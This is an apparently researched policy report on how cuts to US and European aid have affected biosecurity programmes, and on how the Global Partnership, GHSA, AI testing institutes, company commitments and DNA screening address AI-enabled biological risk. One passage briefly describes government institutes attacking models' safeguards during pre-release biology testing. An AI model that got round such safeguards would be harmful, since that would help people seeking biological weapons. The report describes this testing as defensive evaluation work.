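Expertise in Washington has shrunk too. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants noted that the White House no longer had a working central office to coordinate biosecurity. They saw this as the latest turn in a "boom-and-bust cycle" of presidential interest that has lasted nearly 30 years, so partner countries had reason to expect a downturn eventually.

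### Cuts proposed and cuts made

The administration has proposed much deeper budget cuts than Congress has accepted. For fiscal year 2026 it asked for $31.5 billion for the State Department and foreign aid, 41% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs*. It also wanted to cancel $22.3 billion that Congress had already approved. The House committee's bill provided almost $50 billion, a cut of 6.5%. Trump signed the final law on 3 February 2026, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026).

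The Pentagon also considered drastic cuts. WIRED's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes* describes internal memos on reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) and related work. One Pentagon source said a cut of more than 60% would cripple the programme and that elimination was possible. Neither happened. CTR received $296.1 million for 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Security Cooperation Justification Book*, and only slightly less for 2026.

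| | What the administration sought | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Withdrawal | Took effect in January 2026 |
| USAID | Closure | Stopped running aid in July 2025 |
| State Department and foreign aid, 2026 | 41% below 2025 | House bill 6.5% below 2025; final law signed in February 2026 |
| CTR, 2026 | 4.5% below 2025 | Congress agreed |
| CTR, 2027 | 22% below 2026 | A request to Congress |

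The biological part of CTR has lost more than these totals suggest, since the House plan for 2026 gave it almost a third less than Congress provided for 2023. The Pentagon's budget books list only the CTR total, so they don't show how much of that fall came before Trump returned to office.

A programme can also keep its funding but change its purpose. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is reshaping CTR to fit the administration's review of foreign aid. At the State Department, the threat reduction office now aims to stop the Chinese Communist Party from exploiting American technology, including biotechnology and AI, according to the Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation's *2026 CTR Non-Proliferation Programing*. The department still offers biosecurity grants, but an office concerned with American intellectual property has little reason to help a veterinary laboratory secure badly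 stored anthrax.

Approved budgets also overstate how much money reaches laboratories if officials cancel contracts or spend slowly. Joe Dieleman, who tracks health funding at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, told Think Global Health that the cuts were proving bigger than his team had expected. The administration has again asked for some of its deepest cuts in foreign affairs for 2027, according to USGLC's *FY27 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026).

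### European cuts

An article on the opinion site Fair Observer puts the cut in health aid at 67% for the United States, 39% for the United Kingdom, 33% for France, 12% for Germany and 11% for Finland. These figures cover all health aid, most of which has little to do with biosecurity.

Britain's aid cut did affect laboratories. In February 2025 the government decided to cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. That July it confirmed that it would stop funding the Fleming Fund, which had equipped laboratories in Africa and Asia to track drug-resistant bacteria. Staff at these laboratories grow and identify dangerous bacteria, so their skills and equipment are useful in other outbreaks. Britain still helps fund the Health Security Partnership in Africa.

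The effect of the aid cuts on Germany's and France's biosecurity projects is harder to see. Germany is no longer a listed donor to the Health Security Partnership, but that may be unrelated to the cuts. France holds the Global Partnership's presidency this year, although it has cut its health aid by a third.

Direct health aid from all rich donors combined is likely to fall by 29–46%, or $5–8 billion, between 2024 and 2026, according to the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026). Poor countries can't easily replace the lost money for outbreak preparedness, because almost 80% of their funding for it comes from abroad. The OECD expects health aid to fall by 46.6% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5% in Uganda, both of which had Ebola cases when it made the projection. These figures can't show whether the cuts contributed to the late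 recognition of the outbreak in Congo.

### A surveillance network that closed

In 2020 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases, a network that worked with partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America to look for new viruses. NIH planned to spend about $82 million on the network over five years. In June 2025 NIH ended the funding, calling the research unsafe for Americans and a poor use of public money.

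Some partners had other support. Redeemer's University in Nigeria, which took part in the network's West African centre, also helps lead Sentinel, the surveillance project that later won $100 million from the MacArthur Foundation. Sentinel already existed and won the money through a competition, so the award wasn't a rescue of the NIH network. Partners without a well-known second project had less other support.

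The Lugar Center in Georgia survived its own loss of American project money in 2024 because the Georgian government was already paying the basic costs. In both cases, the work that continued had a second source of funds before the first ended. That is a good reason to ask recipients to pay part of the cost early, though a poor country may have to take the money from its clinics.

### Who has filled the gap?

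No donor has replaced the United States. Canada is the most obvious candidate, but its whole threat reduction programme has a core budget of about US$53 million, and the proposed CTR cut for 2027 is about US$61 million. Canada would have to more than double its programme to make up for that one cut. Its 2025 budget instead reduced international assistance, which pays for the programme, by C$2.7 billion over four years.

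The European Union still supports the BWC, but its latest grant is far too small to replace American projects. South Korea's aid and disease control agencies support a GHSA project in Ghana that strengthened surveillance, laboratories and staff training during the 2025 mpox response, according to the Global Health Security Network. The project is in its second phase, so South Korea didn't start it in response to the American cuts.

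Africa CDC wants African governments to spend more of their own money and outside donors to be more predictable. It can help governments plan and can press them to pay, but it can't levy taxes, and it relies on donors itself. Foundations can move faster, but none of the main private funders has offered to take over the Pentagon's network of partner laboratories.

### How the Pandemic Fund allocates money

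The Pandemic Fund is the largest pool of money devoted to outbreak preparedness in poorer countries. Governments and foundations set it up at the World Bank in 2022 and contribute voluntarily. Unlike the Global Partnership, it combines contributions in a single fund, and its board decides how to spend them. Donor and recipient governments have equal numbers of seats on the board.

A country applies during a funding round, together with at least one of 14 approved organisations, which include development banks and UN agencies. Groups of countries and regional bodies can apply too. Outside experts review the proposals, and the board chooses among them. The money then goes to the approved organisations, which carry out the project with the government.

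The Pandemic Fund has awarded $1.4 billion in three rounds to 67 projects covering 128 countries (*2nd Progress Report Executive Summary*, 2026). Sub-Saharan Africa received 44% of the money. Applicants asked for more than six times what was available. In the latest round, in February 2026, the board awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

The Fund also advertises a portfolio of $11.5 billion, but $4.0 billion of that is money recipient governments have promised to spend, and $6.1 billion comes from other international funders. Some of these governments and funders might have spent the money anyway, so the total is a poor measure of how much the Fund has added. Its own grants average less than $500 million a year, under a tenth of the fall in yearly health aid that the OECD projects. This is only a rough comparison, because much of the lost aid was for HIV and malaria.

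The Fund also doesn't directly replace threat reduction programmes. It concentrates on surveillance, laboratories and health workers, and it reports building or improving 353 laboratories. Its results summary gives no figure for secured pathogen collections. A government could include safer storage in a laboratory project, but it would have to prioritise that over everything else it wanted.

Pooling the money makes the Fund slower than a single donor. It planned to open the third round to countries in March 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding*. The board made its choices that November and allocated the money three months later, almost a year after the planned opening. The Fund moved faster in the mpox emergency, when it gave $129 million to five projects in ten African countries. It has since adopted procedures for emergencies. A fourth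 round, which opened in April 2026, sets aside money for high-risk countries that have never had a grant and lets them apply at any time over a year.

The Pandemic Fund depends on many of the same donors as the other initiatives. By November 2024 it had pledges of $982 million towards its $2 billion target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*. The Biden administration, which then had two months left in office, had pledged up to $667 million of that, or about two thirds, but needed Congress to provide the money.

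The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a much larger voluntary pooled fund, cut $1.43 billion from the $13.1 billion in grants it had already offered countries for 2023–2025 because it was unsure how much donors would pay, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*.

### Are treaty bodies any safer?

Parties to the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention owe assessed dues, meaning that a fixed scale sets each government's share. Governments still owe this money after a new president takes office or in a bad budget year, but donors' voluntary projects have no such protection.

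Dues can also arrive late. The United States usually pays international bodies late in the calendar year because its budget year starts in October, and some governments fall years behind. In 2018, BWC parties set up a reserve to keep the treaty's meetings and staff going when dues are late. The reserve consists of voluntary contributions, so the treaty relies on willing donors even to cover gaps in its fixed income.

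A large member can also leave or refuse to pay. The United States left WHO without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, about $260 million. WHO was especially exposed because dues cover only a minority of its budget and voluntary grants cover most of the rest. Its remaining members had agreed in May 2025 to raise their dues by 20%, a step that informal groupings have no way to take.

The OECD's figures suggest that money for international organisations falls more slowly than direct aid. The OECD expects contributions to these organisations to drop by 3.4% in 2026, the third yearly fall in a row, compared with the drop of 29–46% in direct health aid over two years. The comparison is rough because the 3.4% figure covers all kinds of organisations and both voluntary payments and dues.

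The BWC's dues are also steady partly because they are tiny. If compulsory dues had to fund laboratories abroad, many parties would probably object, and under the consensus rule a single objection would block the plan.

### Do flexibility and fragility have the same cause?

Each member of the Global Partnership controls its own money, so Canada can fund a course in Kenya without asking anyone, and the United States can cancel one as freely. A rule that stopped members from leaving projects would also make them slower to start new ones. The Pandemic Fund fits this pattern. Donors can't easily take back money they have paid in, and applicants wait months for a decision.

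But the damage a departure does depends on the donor's share of the funding, not on its freedom to leave. Suppose ten donors each pay a tenth of a programme's costs. If one leaves, the others can cover the loss by paying about 11% more. If instead one donor pays 60% and leaves, the others must pay two and a half times as much as before. Chatham House has warned that a few countries provide much of the Partnership's money. Members could reduce this dependence by recruiting more donors.

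Recruiting more donors would help less if they all cut funding at once, as the United States, Britain, France and Germany have done. Longer commitments, such as Canada's three-year grant for BWC work, would give some protection. A donor can choose its projects freely and still promise to fund them to completion, although a later government may break the promise.

Another way to protect the money is to describe it as defence spending. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" at the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026. CTR's budget has so far shrunk much less than American health aid, which gives the idea some support. But paying for the work from defence budgets would strengthen the suspicions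 of governments that already think foreign laboratories may be doing military work.

The United States is due to chair the G7 in 2027, which would also make it president of the Global Partnership. It would then set the Partnership's priorities for the year while asking Congress to cut the US threat reduction budget by a fifth.

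## What have the Global Partnership and the GHSA done about AI?

Both groupings have taken up AI since 2024, but they have mostly issued statements and plans. The Global Partnership has gone further than the GHSA, with a technology strategy in 2025 and an 18-month pilot programme that began in spring 2026. Participants in the pilot are supposed to propose projects, and members would then decide whether to fund them.

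Few of the public texts on AI from the Global Partnership or the GHSA include a deadline, a sum of money or the name of whoever is to act, which makes any promises in them harder to check.

### APP3's statement of 2024

In June 2024, APP3, the GHSA's working group on biosafety and biosecurity, published a statement on AI and other new technologies. The group noted benefits, such as the rapid design of some COVID-19 vaccines, but warned that AI tools and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, could together cause serious harm.

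In the text hosted by the Global Health Security Agenda, APP3 "seeks to" support, encourage and promote a range of measures. The text includes no budget or deadline, and no country commits to passing a law or reporting back.

The most specific passages concern synthesis screening. APP3 repeated a call made during the pandemic for countries to write standard guidance on how, where and under what conditions people may safely make pathogens or parts of them. It also encouraged DNA suppliers worldwide to comply with an American screening framework so that they could sell to researchers funded by the US government. Suppliers with many American customers had a good reason to comply, but the incentive came from American research budgets, which APP3 did not control.

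APP3 also praised President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had directed officials to develop that framework. The United States shared APP3's chair at the time, so the group was endorsing a policy of one of its own leaders. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about seven months after the statement. Some of what agencies had produced under the order survived, but suppliers could no longer count on the policy behind it. APP3's other members had not changed their minds, but part of their common position now relied on a revoked order. They could have avoided this by writing out the screening standard they wanted, so that each country could adopt it regardless of US policy.

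In the same statement, APP3 also backed two documents that no single government can revoke: WHO's guidance on responsible use of the life sciences, and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Canada, a Global Partnership member, had supported the development of the WHO guidance, which came out in 2022, according to a Partnership list of biosecurity news.

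APP3 also wanted an international "AI-Bio Forum" to develop safeguards for AI models. The idea came from a report by NTI, which had helped to coordinate APP3 and went on to run such a body itself, the AIxBio Global Forum. Teran reports that the Forum had a full meeting planned for December 2024. APP3 got its forum probably because NTI already intended to run one. APP3 copied five other recommendations from the same report, including a "radically new, more agile approach" to national rules on AI and biology, but left governments and companies to decide what that approach would involve.

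### Canada's workshop at Wilton Park

Canada put technology on the Global Partnership's agenda when it took over the presidency in 2025. Cindy Termorshuizen, the prime minister's representative for G7 summits, opened the members' meeting in Ottawa on 12 February. In her speech, *Global Partnership Working Group* (Termorshuizen, 2025), she said technologies such as AI, robotics, biotechnology and 3D printing could "shorten the path to WMD [weapons of mass destruction] development". She asked members to find specific ways to reduce the danger and to use the same technologies against proliferation. The speech set a direction for the year but did not commit any other member to spend money.

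From 2 to 4 June, Canada brought together weapons specialists, technology companies and academics at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre. It commissioned a background paper from Cindy Vestergaard of the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025) covers AI, synthetic biology, 3D printing and quantum technology. One of its examples is an experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery tool to identify 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents, in under six hours.

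Vestergaard's survey also dated quickly. She thought that agentic AI, meaning systems that set and pursue goals on their own, might be a decade away, though she noted that more limited agents were already automating complex tasks. By 2026, AI agents could operate biological design tools for their users. A survey of AI probably needs updating every few months to help donors choose projects.

Wilton Park's report on the workshop, *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), acknowledges that "little has been done to date to develop effective programmatic responses" to these technologies. Partnership members had paid for some useful tools, including INTERPOL's BioTracker, which uses machine learning to give early warning of biological threats. Another project, MATCH, tested a shared digital ledger for declaring transfers of chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. But the report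 describes these efforts as largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". Many governments in the global South were not part of the discussion.

Participants proposed several remedies:

- regular horizon scanning, which means searching for new technologies that could matter before they cause trouble
- a shared risk assessment, with one part for the Partnership's own priorities and another for work with technology firms
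- a map of companies, universities and other groups whose work bears on these weapons, including small firms that may not realise it does
- exercises based on invented scenarios, some of them set in the global South
- descriptions of problems for companies to solve, modelled on a NATO programme for start-ups

Under these proposals, if someone released a free design tool that made it easier to alter a toxin, a scanning team would notice it and members would rate the danger on a common scale. The Partnership could then describe the problem to companies and ask them for a way to detect the altered toxin. At present, Canada and Italy might learn of the tool separately and reach different conclusions, or neither might hear of it.

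The participants also considered the risks of searching for weaknesses. Software companies often hold open events where outsiders hunt for flaws in their products. Wilton Park warns that such events are a poor way to find weaknesses related to CBRN weapons because they might create new risks. It recommends more controlled methods.

Most of the proposals would help members understand or use AI. The report lists evaluating and monitoring AI models among its longer-term ideas, but only in a single line, with no detail on who would do it or how they would get access to the models. The report is a rapporteur's summary, so no government has to accept any of it.

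### The principles and the technology strategy

Members revised the Partnership's principles in the same year. Under the seventh, they undertake to identify, assess and reduce new threats, including those from "emerging disruptive technologies" and disinformation. They also undertake to use new tools, "such as artificial intelligence", to reduce threats, according to the Global Partnership. AI appears by name only as a tool, though it presumably counts as a disruptive technology too. An official who wanted to fund safety tests of AI models could therefore cite the principle, but it does not oblige anyone to fund them.

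In August 2025, the G7 governments' senior non-proliferation officials listed AI and biotechnology among technologies that bring great benefits but also create security threats (G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group, 2025). They committed to "mitigating the risks", partly through projects under the Global Partnership. They also promised to coordinate export controls and to seek expert-level work on biosafety and biosecurity.

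The directors used the word "commit", which is stronger than anything in APP3's statement, but they gave no sum or date. They listed AI and biotechnology as separate items, along with drones, robotics and quantum computing, and did not discuss what might happen when people use AI in biology. Most of their statement was about nuclear weapons, Iran, North Korea and the war in Ukraine.

The Partnership's own strategy came out of the Wilton Park discussions. While the strategy was being prepared, the Global Partnership (2025) posted an invitation on social media for anyone who wanted to contribute to send an email. By the end of Canada's presidency, members had launched a strategy and action plan on "WMD-relevant technologies", a category that includes AI, 3D printing, drones and gene editing. Canada said in its farewell message that the purpose was to identify how the Partnership could anticipate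 and reduce the dangers and, where possible, use the technologies for deterrence, detection and response.

The strategy's breadth is a weakness for biosecurity. The Chatham House evaluation found that members lacked a single pressing problem to unite them. AI-enabled biological risk might have become that problem, but the strategy also covers drones and 3D-printed parts, and each member can choose the technology it finds most interesting.

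The work is also done outside the Partnership's biological group, in the group for problems common to all the weapon types, which agreed its own list of aims in November 2025. The Global Partnership's *CBRN Security* lists this group's three subjects as export controls, disinformation, and the benefits and risks of the new technologies. Officials from the British and French defence ministries chair the group, with Vestergaard as "friend of the chair". The five aims on the biological group's page don't mention AI, although the aim of preventing deliberate misuse of biological agents could cover it.

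This arrangement makes some sense because a method for testing whether a chatbot helps with nerve agents may also work for viruses. But the people who know which African laboratories need help are mostly in the biological group. If the two groups don't talk often, the technology specialists may design tools that those laboratories can't use.

### The pilot that began in 2026

France took over the presidency of the Global Partnership in January 2026, aiming for better governance, more members and more publicity. In its welcome statement (2026), France wrote that advances in technology were changing the risks but did not name AI. Members met in Paris that February and discussed "emerging risks" and future funding, among other subjects, the ISTC reported.

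The main follow-up to the strategy is IMPACT WMD, a three-part pilot that brings together members, technologists, companies and international organisations. According to the Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD*, the pilot began in spring 2026 and will run for 18 months.

In one, participants agree on principles and a common vocabulary. Vestergaard had warned that the lack of shared terms was holding back work on standards. An AI developer and a weapons inspector can mean different things by "safety" or "verification", and they would have to settle which meaning applied in any contract between them.

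Another part is the horizon scanning proposed at Wilton Park, combined with exercises to identify the most serious risks and opportunities. Members had funded this kind of work before. Canada supported a WHO horizon scan on emerging technologies in 2021 and a second WHO report on the subject in 2023, both listed in the Global Partnership's news. The pilot could add a link from the scan to decisions about projects.

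That link is supposed to come from "technology sprints", short periods in which small teams explore a technology, work out what members need from it and sketch a pilot project. A team might look at whether AI could help a national laboratory spot an unusual genetic sequence, then outline a trial in one country. The trial would still need a donor and a host government. The pilot's page lists no budget and no projects that have come out of a sprint.

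The pilot is scheduled to end in autumn 2027, more than two and a half years after Termorshuizen's speech in Ottawa. AI developers will probably have replaced their best models several times by then. The sprints could produce a project sooner, and any member can fund one before the pilot ends. The Partnership's presidency will also pass from France to the United States halfway through the pilot, which will be an early test of the new Coordination Unit.

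### What other G7 officials did in 2026

The G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2026) devoted its next statement on a major treaty, issued on 24 April, to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ahead of a conference to review it. The group did not build on its promise about AI in that statement.

At their June summit in Evian, France, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the most advanced AI models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. This might let more governments test the models for biological risk, if the scheme goes ahead and its terms allow testing.

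The clearest G7 reference to AI and biological weapons came on 20 October, when digital ministers met online. France, as chair, issued a statement that named malicious cyber activity and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as misuses of the most advanced models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarised the statement from the Japanese government's translation in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Ministers discussed how developers could reduce risks at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

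One option was a high-level group to coordinate the G7's bodies if AI caused a serious, fast-moving problem. Ministers did not decide to create it. A footnote lists four existing G7 channels they could build on, three for cybersecurity and one for general digital policy. The list omits the Global Partnership, the G7's main forum for work against biological weapons.

This omission matters because a biological incident involving AI would cross the same boundaries. If a company found that a user had obtained dangerous help from its model, it would probably contact an AI or cybersecurity agency. Most officials who know about pathogens and have partners in foreign laboratories work elsewhere. Members could fix this fairly easily by adding a Partnership official to whatever group they create.

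The October session on AI security was also small. Only the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took part, although Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the ministers to discuss protecting children online.

In November, Canada and other governments published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). It opens by stating a shared responsibility to build advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". That wording is too general to give biosecurity officials a specific task.

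### Has anyone paid for a project?

| Type of step | What there is so far |
|---|---|
| Statements | APP3, 2024; the AI clause in the Partnership's principles, 2025; G7 non-proliferation directors, 2025; the chair of the G7 digital ministers, 2026 |
| Plans | Wilton Park proposals, technology strategy and action plan, and aims of the CBRN group, all 2025; IMPACT WMD, 2026 |
| Funded projects | Older work such as BioTracker and the WHO reports; no project named on the IMPACT WMD page |
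| Measured results | None in the Partnership's summary of the Chatham House evaluation |

The funded projects in the table all started before the strategy, so they can't be results of it. The 2025 project list doesn't seem to include any that are. Davenport mentions projects on detecting biological agents, but the emerging-technology work she highlights concerns cyber weaknesses in small nuclear reactors. The presidency publishes each year's list after the year ends, so a member may already have funded a project in 2026 that outsiders will learn about in 2027.

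Members have so far found it easier to treat AI as a tool than as a threat, because a foreign ministry can buy laboratory software much as it buys freezers but has no obvious project to fund when the danger comes from a private company's model. However, better laboratory software does not stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

It is too early to expect results from the pilot, and Chatham House finished its evaluation before the pilot started. BioTracker is a better candidate for testing now. For each recent outbreak in the countries it covers, INTERPOL could compare the date of the system's first warning with the date the health ministry recognised the outbreak. INTERPOL would also need to count false alarms, since police who receive too many will stop reading the warnings.

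## Which informal arrangements reach AI developers and DNA suppliers?

Informal arrangements have more influence over DNA suppliers than over AI developers. Members of the Global Partnership deal mostly with other governments, but several other bodies work directly with companies. Public institutes test AI models, an industry consortium sets rules for checking DNA orders, and the Australia Group coordinates export controls on laboratory equipment. None of them can fine a company or block a product, so they rely on companies to cooperate or on governments to write their standards into law.

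### Five checkpoints

An attempt to cause biological harm with AI would pass through several stages, and at each one somebody could notice it or refuse to help. The table shows the informal arrangements closest to each stage.

| Checkpoint | Informal arrangement | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model before release | Network of AI institutes; companies' own commitments | The network can't require anything; each company applies its own limits |
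| Biological design tool and its training data | Scientists' pledges; conditions set by funders such as CEPI | Only what signatories and grantees have accepted |
| DNA or RNA order | International Gene Synthesis Consortium; IBBIS | Consortium members must follow its protocol; IBBIS offers tools and advice |
| Export of equipment or pathogens | Australia Group | Participants agree to license listed items under their own laws |
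| Detection of an outbreak | GHSA; Global Partnership | Nothing; the duty to report comes from the International Health Regulations |

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, divides the problem similarly, covering general-purpose models, biological data, design tools and DNA synthesis separately before turning to detection.

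The early checks could prevent the most harm, because people are already ill by the time a hospital detects an outbreak. But the people who make these checks have ambiguous evidence. A student's question about how a virus enters cells may look much like an attacker's. A DNA order is easier to judge because it has a definite sequence, a buyer and a delivery address.

### How public institutes test AI models

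Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models for dangerous abilities. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2024 the two institutes, which then had "safety" in their names, jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both tests included biology.

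Testers usually start with questions written by specialists, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, and compare the model's answers with those of human experts. They may also give the model biologists' software and see whether it can finish a longer task. Written answers don't show what a beginner could do in a laboratory, so AISI has also studied how people with little training perform laboratory tasks with a model's help. Testers also try to defeat the model's safeguards and report any weaknesses to the developer so that it can fix them.

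The developer decides what to do with the results, and neither institute can block a release. Developers have mostly given the institutes access under voluntary agreements. Developers have some reason to cooperate because governments have specialists and classified information about weapons that a company can't easily get elsewhere.

The UK government may want firmer powers. It plans to examine options for a law to reduce the risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". AISI is due to publish a second report on trends in advanced models, including their abilities in biology, after its first in December 2025.

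### The network of AI institutes

AISI and CAISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (AISI, 2026). Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

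The new name fits the members' joint work, which is mostly on how to measure AI systems reliably. In San Diego, members and company representatives discussed good practice for automated tests. NIST (2026) reports that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft guidance it had published for comment. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference.

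Common methods would help with biology too, but the joint tests that members published in 2024 and 2025 covered subjects such as language, fraud and cybersecurity. Biological tests are harder to share among ten governments because the questions and answers can be dangerous. The institutes probably do more biological testing alone, in pairs or with developers.

China is not a member, so the network gives its members no direct way to test a Chinese model before release. The AIxBio Global Forum's group on evaluation includes Chinese participants, but it works only with public information.

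### What AI companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but several have included thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

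These promises have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies had a commercial reason to avoid stricter safeguards, which can block legitimate questions and annoy paying customers.

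Each company also judges its own models and can change its thresholds when they become inconvenient, and competitors that never signed have made no commitment. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, lets its members share information about threats and weaknesses, but it doesn't license models or punish developers. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so some of what companies once volunteered to do is now compulsory in the EU.

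### Design tools and the data behind them

Many biological design tools come from university teams, who release them free so that other scientists can use and check them. These teams are harder to reach than a few large AI companies. They may have no safety staff, and a doctoral student may have written much of the software.

In 2024 more than a hundred scientists who use AI to design proteins signed a set of voluntary commitments, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. That promise doesn't bind other people who download the signatories' tools.

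Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a tool's training. The team behind Evo 2, an openly released model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. A model that has learned little about these viruses should be less able to design them. The team made that choice itself, and another team could decide differently.

Funders have more power here than any group of states. CEPI already requires its grantees to consider the risks of AI design tools. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026 that calls for monitoring AI dangers. The director of the National Institutes of Health wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for evaluating and reporting such research. Such a policy could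 reach university teams with federal grants, but a team that pays for its own computing would be much harder to reach.

Britain has published guidance for major holders of genomic data and will decide later whether to make it law. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would create an advisory group to monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The group would advise officials on which tools to worry about, but others would have to act on its advice.

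### What happens to a DNA order

Suppose a veterinary laboratory in Kenya is developing a test for anthrax and orders a piece of DNA from the anthrax bacterium. The supplier's software matches the sequence to a dangerous pathogen. A specialist reviews the match and asks the laboratory who it is, what it wants the DNA for and whether it has the necessary permits. If the answers are convincing, the supplier ships the order and keeps a record.

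DNA suppliers began to screen orders after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American practice since then as a series of reactive steps by government and private bodies. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to set common safeguards. Its members follow a protocol for screening both the sequence ordered and the customer. A company that ignores the protocol could lose its membership but could still sell DNA.

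DNA suppliers can also follow an international standard, ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It sets requirements for making synthetic genes, including biosecurity screening. Suppliers can use it to show customers in any country that they follow a recognised procedure. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, wants American rules to align with ISO standards.

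The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to make screening cheap enough for small companies. Its main product is the Common Mechanism, free software that checks ordered sequences for signs of danger. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists it with two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, and credits low-cost tools with helping more companies screen. The software saves a small supplier the cost of writing its own, but the supplier still needs someone who can interpret a match and question a customer.

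IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* argues that two decades of promoting these voluntary efforts have not produced enough coverage or effectiveness, citing several studies that tested suppliers. Sentinel Bio, which supports IBBIS, wants more than 80% of suppliers and equipment makers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026).

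Outsiders may find it hard to check progress towards those targets. Sentinel Bio also wants policies to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are weakest, but the same secrecy would keep customers from learning that a supplier is careless. A public body could partly solve this problem by testing suppliers in private and reporting only overall results.

### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined a public call for Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Their letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), also calls for the law to cover the machines that make DNA and to require suppliers to keep records. Investigators could use those records to trace a threat to its source even if screening had missed it.

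The letter notes that AI models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but describes the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed". Its signatories argue that screening is worth having whatever one thinks of AI. That argument probably helped attract people who often disagree with each other, such as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher sceptical of many claims about AI, and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies.

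Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, points out that these companies' own technology helped create the threat. The letter asks Congress to place legal duties on DNA suppliers and equipment makers but not on AI developers, so its most famous signatories, the AI CEOs, were asking for regulation of other industries. But leaders of DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Their companies already screen orders voluntarily, and a law would make less careful competitors bear the same cost.

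The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session. By mid-November it had passed neither of the two main bills.

### Where screening is compulsory

By late 2026, screening was compulsory for some American suppliers, but no general law in force in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom required every supplier to screen.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
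| United States | Federal policy from 5 November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
| California | Law approved on 30 September 2026 | DNA suppliers and equipment makers that produce or sell in the state |
| European Union | Proposed regulation | Nobody yet |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Nobody is obliged to comply; the government is considering a law |

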